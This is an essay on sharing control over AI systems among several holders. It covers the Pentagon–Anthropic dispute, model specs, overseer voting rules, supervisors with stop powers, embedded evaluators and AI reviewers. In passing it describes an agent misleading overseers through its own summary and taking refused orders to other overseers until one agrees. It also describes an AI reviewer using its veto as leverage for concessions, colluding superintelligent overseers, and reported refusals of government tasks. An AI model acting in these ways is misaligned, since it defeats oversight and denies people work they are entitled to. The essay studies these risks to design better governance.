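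The critics might answer that the danger of losing control of an AI deters people from building one to seize power. It probably deters some of them, and a safety technique that only seemed to work could remove their caution while the danger remained. But the danger is least likely to deter the rulers who most need to be stopped, those who are reckless, desperate or overconfident.

The objection applies to some kinds of research more than others. A method for making an AI adopt any goal its owner chooses is as useful to a dictator as to a hospital. Research that demonstrates how AI systems go wrong helps a dictator much less and may make him more cautious. Monitoring falls in between, because a ruler could use it to keep his AI obedient, but a court or parliament could use it to find out what he had ordered. The critics are right that control is not enough, but they don't show that less control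 would be better. Somebody has to decide which orders an AI should refuse, and developers and governments are already fighting over who that should be.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

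The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both sides' reasons. Anthropic said Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

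On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A California judge blocked the wider government ban in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

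In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating a contract after the designation. But Michael said in September that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

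Later that month, two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). They noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an operation abroad, which had left officials unsure that Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

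Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The one before the California judge concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The California judge traced one set of refusals to a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The judge described the dispute over a military operation as a comment by an unnamed executive, after which Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

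On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

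The contract gave Anthropic much less power than the word "veto" suggests. According to the California ruling, the company had no technical way to enforce the two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. It could hardly detect a breach, so the limits restrained only officials willing to keep their promises. Restrictions built into the model can also stop officials who would break them.

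The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about who should set such limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's conditions can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Anthropic is indeed unelected, but an "all lawful uses" standard lets the executive make the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret. Congress could answer both objections by writing the two limits into law.

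The appeals court's reasoning could also work against law-following AI. Such an AI must be built to refuse some orders, and officials can never be certain beforehand which ones. Unless Congress required those refusals, a future defence secretary might cite them as a reason to exclude the AI.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Earlier versions gave the most authority to OpenAI's rules, followed by the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, and then those of users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

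The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of it, but within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and under human oversight. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

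Firm boundaries offer some protection against an ambitious user, because none of his instructions should be able to remove them. If the hospital's agent used an OpenAI model, the hospital's director could not authorise the agent to cross them either. Publishing the document also lets outsiders criticise the boundaries and compare them with what the models do. But the company that sets the boundaries can also revise them, and the people they affect have no vote.

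O'Keefe and colleagues think developers' own values are a weak basis for overriding a user's lawful request. They cite the anger in 2024 when Gemini, which Google had tried to make more inclusive, produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. They consider law a better basis, partly because courts can settle disputes about what it means. An earlier Model Spec told models to comply with applicable laws.

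Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, also gives the developer the leading role. Kolt points out that the January 2026 version doesn't list compliance with the law among its hard constraints, and that five employees and several Claude models wrote it. He quotes Amodei's suggestion that every company's constitution could be required to begin with a common section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt proposes that the law could be that section.

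A common section would set some boundaries for every company, but the government that wrote it would gain influence over every model at once. Governments can already pressure developers individually. The Pentagon could not remove Claude's built-in restrictions by order, but it could exclude the company that set them, and other developers that want military contracts now have a reason to set the boundaries the Pentagon prefers.

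## Dividing control among several holders

A developer that sets an AI's boundaries alone can loosen them without anyone else's agreement when a powerful customer objects. Constitutions address this problem by dividing authority, so that certain actions need more than one party's consent. For example, the US president commands the army but depends on Congress for the money to pay it.

Designers can limit an AI in a similar way. Bostrom's capability controls include stunting, which limits a system's abilities or information, and tripwires, which shut the system down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. The hospital could let its purchasing agent see only prices and stock levels, and a tripwire could halt the agent if it tried to contact an unlisted supplier.

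Unlike these controls, constitutional checks have people motivated to defend them. James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He expected politicians to defend their own branch of government against the others because they wanted to keep its powers. Whoever runs an AI can usually disconnect its tripwire. If the hospital's director can do this alone, the tripwire restrains the agent but not her. Requiring the regulator's consent as well would make it restrain them both.

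### Three overseers, three voting rules

Suppose the hospital sends each large order to the purchasing manager, a pharmacist and an accountant. Each of the three approves one in ten harmful orders and refuses one in ten legitimate orders, and their mistakes are independent.

In a simple model, three holders vote on each order, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. If all three must agree, a harmful order passes only when all of them are wrong, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. But a legitimate order passes only when all of them are right, which happens 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the time, so the rule blocks the other 27.1%. If any one holder can approve an order, 27.1% of harmful orders pass and 0.1% of legitimate orders are blocked. Under majority rule, a mistake requires at least two wrong votes, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of the time for both kinds of order.

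Now suppose half of each overseer's mistakes come from information that all three share, such as the agent's own summary of the order, so that a misleading summary misleads all three at once.

| Rule | Harmful orders approved, independent mistakes | Legitimate orders blocked, independent mistakes | Harmful orders approved, half of mistakes shared | Legitimate orders blocked, half of mistakes shared |
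|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With the shared summary, unanimity lets through 50 times as many harmful orders as before. It is then hardly safer than majority rule, yet it blocks over three times as many legitimate orders. If the three holders' mistakes all came from the summary, every rule would have a 10% error rate, and the hospital would be paying three people to do the work of one. It would do better to give the manager the wards' own requests, the pharmacist the suppliers' certificates and the accountant a count of the stockroom.

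The best rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 orders, 10 of them harmful, majority rule approves an average of 0.28 harmful orders and blocks about 28 legitimate ones. Unanimity, if mistakes are independent, approves 0.01 and blocks about 268. Unanimity is better only if approving a harmful order does roughly 900 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, or more. That is unlikely for dressings but quite possible for a decision to let the agent edit its own audit records, since that decision might be irreversible.

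If the agent can take a refused order to other overseers until one accepts it, then in practice one overseer's approval is enough, regardless of the hospital's written policy.

Requiring unanimity also restrains a dishonest director, because she has to win over all three overseers instead of one. But unanimity gives each overseer a veto, which they can sell. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do so, and reform became almost impossible.

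### Named people and a supervisor with a stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of divided control to the companies that build AI. It argues that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can check and warn but cannot stop anything.

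The design first assigns a named owner to every consequential decision, such as releasing a model or letting agents run. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anybody could still reverse it. A supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior employees could object without fear of punishment. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

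The supervisor would be a team with an employee's access to the company. A pooled fund would pay for it, and the chief executive could not dismiss the person with the power to halt work. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the company still refused to act, the supervisor could halt anything on a short published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list include training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

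The supervisor would also need to recognise danger in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident in May 2026, but recognised its significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how long each generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. They also want companies to say in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step.

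The supervisor would not be fully independent. It would rely on the company for access and for help in interpreting what it saw, and many of the people qualified for the job have worked for such a company or will later. Supervisors may also hesitate to use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but it never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

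The power to stop training or release would come from a contract, which binds only companies that sign it. A company told to stop years of work might withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the contract "will not hold the unwilling" and that lasting oversight needs a law. At first they ask companies only to publish who holds each power, because any company can do that alone. The stops would begin once enough companies had signed, so that no company fell behind by going first. This makes the plan easier to start but leaves the most reckless developer unrestricted, perhaps for years.

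The paper also lists fifty older checks, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line. These examples show that the idea is familiar, but they don't show how often it works, because the authors chose them as illustrations. Three of the authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### What outsiders can do now

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon followed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, which was too late to catch dangers that arose during training or while the company used the model internally.

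Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

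In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce builds tools for analysing their behaviour. Each organisation has a defined task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo is sending six people for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI had promised.

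The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public so, but readers would not know whether the missing information was serious.

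From 2028, Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. A company that declines to renew an evaluator's contract still cannot lawfully skip the audit. Annual audits are infrequent, however, for an industry whose models improve about tenfold a year on METR's measure of task length.

| Arrangement | Who can look | Who can publish | Who can refuse | Who can stop |
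|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff with employee-like access | METR, after any redactions Anthropic requires | METR can withhold its endorsement, but only Anthropic can refuse a release | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, within agreed limits | Assessors can withhold their endorsement, but only OpenAI can refuse a release | OpenAI |
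| Illinois audits | An independent auditor, once a year | Depends on the disclosure rules | The auditor can decline to support the company's account | Nobody, through the audit alone |

These arrangements divide the power to inspect and to publish among several holders, but a single holder keeps the power to stop the system. The US government stopped a model from outside when it temporarily banned Claude Fable, but that decision was also made by a single holder.

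In September, before METR's team had started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships with companies.

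Gyges is right about authority, but METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator that depends on a company can still embarrass it. The public cannot know how much more a less dependent evaluator would have written.

The way evaluators are paid and chosen raises the same doubt. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both AI companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worried about companies choosing their own reviewers. METR also works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both at once.

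### Who oversees the overseers

Putting another overseer above the supervisor only raises the same question about the new overseer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one". The independent body they propose would have five to seven members with fixed terms, get at most a fifth of its money from any one contributor, and publish its own mistakes.

Overseers can also check one another in a circle, so that no overseer's decision is final. The accountant could review the manager's approvals, the regulator could bar a careless accountant, a court could overturn the regulator's orders, and legislators could change the law the court applies. But a circle fails if its members have reasons to be lenient with one another. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed.

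It therefore matters who can dismiss each overseer and who pays them. Suppose the director hires the purchasing manager, chooses the accountant and decides whether to promote the pharmacist. The three may catch her honest mistakes about as often as the table predicts. But if she wants an order from her brother's company approved, all three have the same reason to agree, and she effectively controls all three votes. The hospital could instead let the regulator choose the accountant and the medical staff choose the pharmacist.

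### AI systems as overseers

Human overseers can't examine thousands of orders a day, so the hospital might give some of the votes to AI reviewers. To keep these reviewers from making the same errors, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing them from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's verdict before it sees the others'.

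Törnberg also suggests making a reviewer's authority depend on its record. He notes that this could reward reviewers for agreeing with the majority and concentrate power in established ones. He wants people to keep authority over the aims of an AI institution and the risks it may take, and to be accountable to everyone affected. These principles come from research on human institutions, and he proposes testing them on matched groups of AI agents working under different rules.

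An AI reviewer is safer with the power to refuse orders than with the power to approve them, because it cannot purchase anything by refusing. If the hospital added an AI reviewer to the three human overseers, with the same independent 10% error rate, and required all four to agree, the share of harmful orders approved would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. The share of legitimate orders blocked would rise from 27.1% to 34.4%. A veto would still give the AI some leverage, since it could block insulin orders until somebody granted it a concession. The human overseers should therefore be able to override the veto, perhaps by a vote of two out of three.

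A much more capable AI would be harder to include. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties. People could suspend or dissolve the role and would have to renew it periodically. Even assuming that the system tries to do its job, Rost finds serious problems.

He compares it with a central bank. The bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. These checks can fail separately, because legislators and their economists can judge for themselves whether inflation is under control. If people could no longer judge a superintelligence's work, they would not understand its explanations, know what to ask or notice when they should replace it. This would be a common-cause failure of all the checks. Legislatures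 might also lawfully expand the AI's role, giving it one new task after another because it had done the earlier ones well.

Rost thinks several superintelligences with different objectives might check one another, which would at least remove the single point of failure. When the systems disagreed, people might not know which was right, but they could treat any disagreement as a reason to wait. Agreement would be less informative, because the systems might be colluding or making the same mistake.

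His argument is about an extreme gap in ability. The hospital can still test a present-day AI reviewer with planted orders, and AI can reasonably hold part of the overseer's role while such tests work. The tests will become less reliable as AI systems surpass the people who write them, which is also when people will most want AI help with oversight.

### Delay and gaps between remits

The main practical objection to divided control is that it is slow. If three overseers review an order one after another and each takes a day, insulin that a hospital needs tonight won't be approved for three days. They could review it at the same time, but the hospital would still have to wait for the slowest.

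Dividing control also creates gaps, because each overseer may do its own job well while nobody does the rest. Rost cites the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Before the crisis, national supervisors each had their own field, but nobody oversaw risk across the whole system. In the hospital, the manager might check quantities, the pharmacist safety and the accountant payments. None of them would notice that the agent's permissions had doubled in a year, or that a supplier's AI was buying from an unapproved manufacturer.

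Overlapping responsibilities would close some gaps, but people may be less careful when they know that two colleagues will check the same order. Suppose this raises each overseer's error rate from 10% to 25%. Under majority rule, the three overseers would approve 15.6% of harmful orders, more than the 10% that one careful overseer would approve alone. Requiring unanimity would keep that to 1.6% but block 58% of legitimate orders. Extra overseers therefore help only if the hospital also tests each of them separately.

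The hospital can limit both problems by using different rules for different decisions. Any one overseer could pause the agent for a day, while its standing orders for essential medicines continued. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, with a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. Large orders could need two votes out of three. Raising the spending limit, adding a supplier or changing the audit could need all three. If the director asks for such changes only a few times a year, the hospital can easily wait a week for each answer. One named person could also be responsible for looking for risks that nobody else covers.
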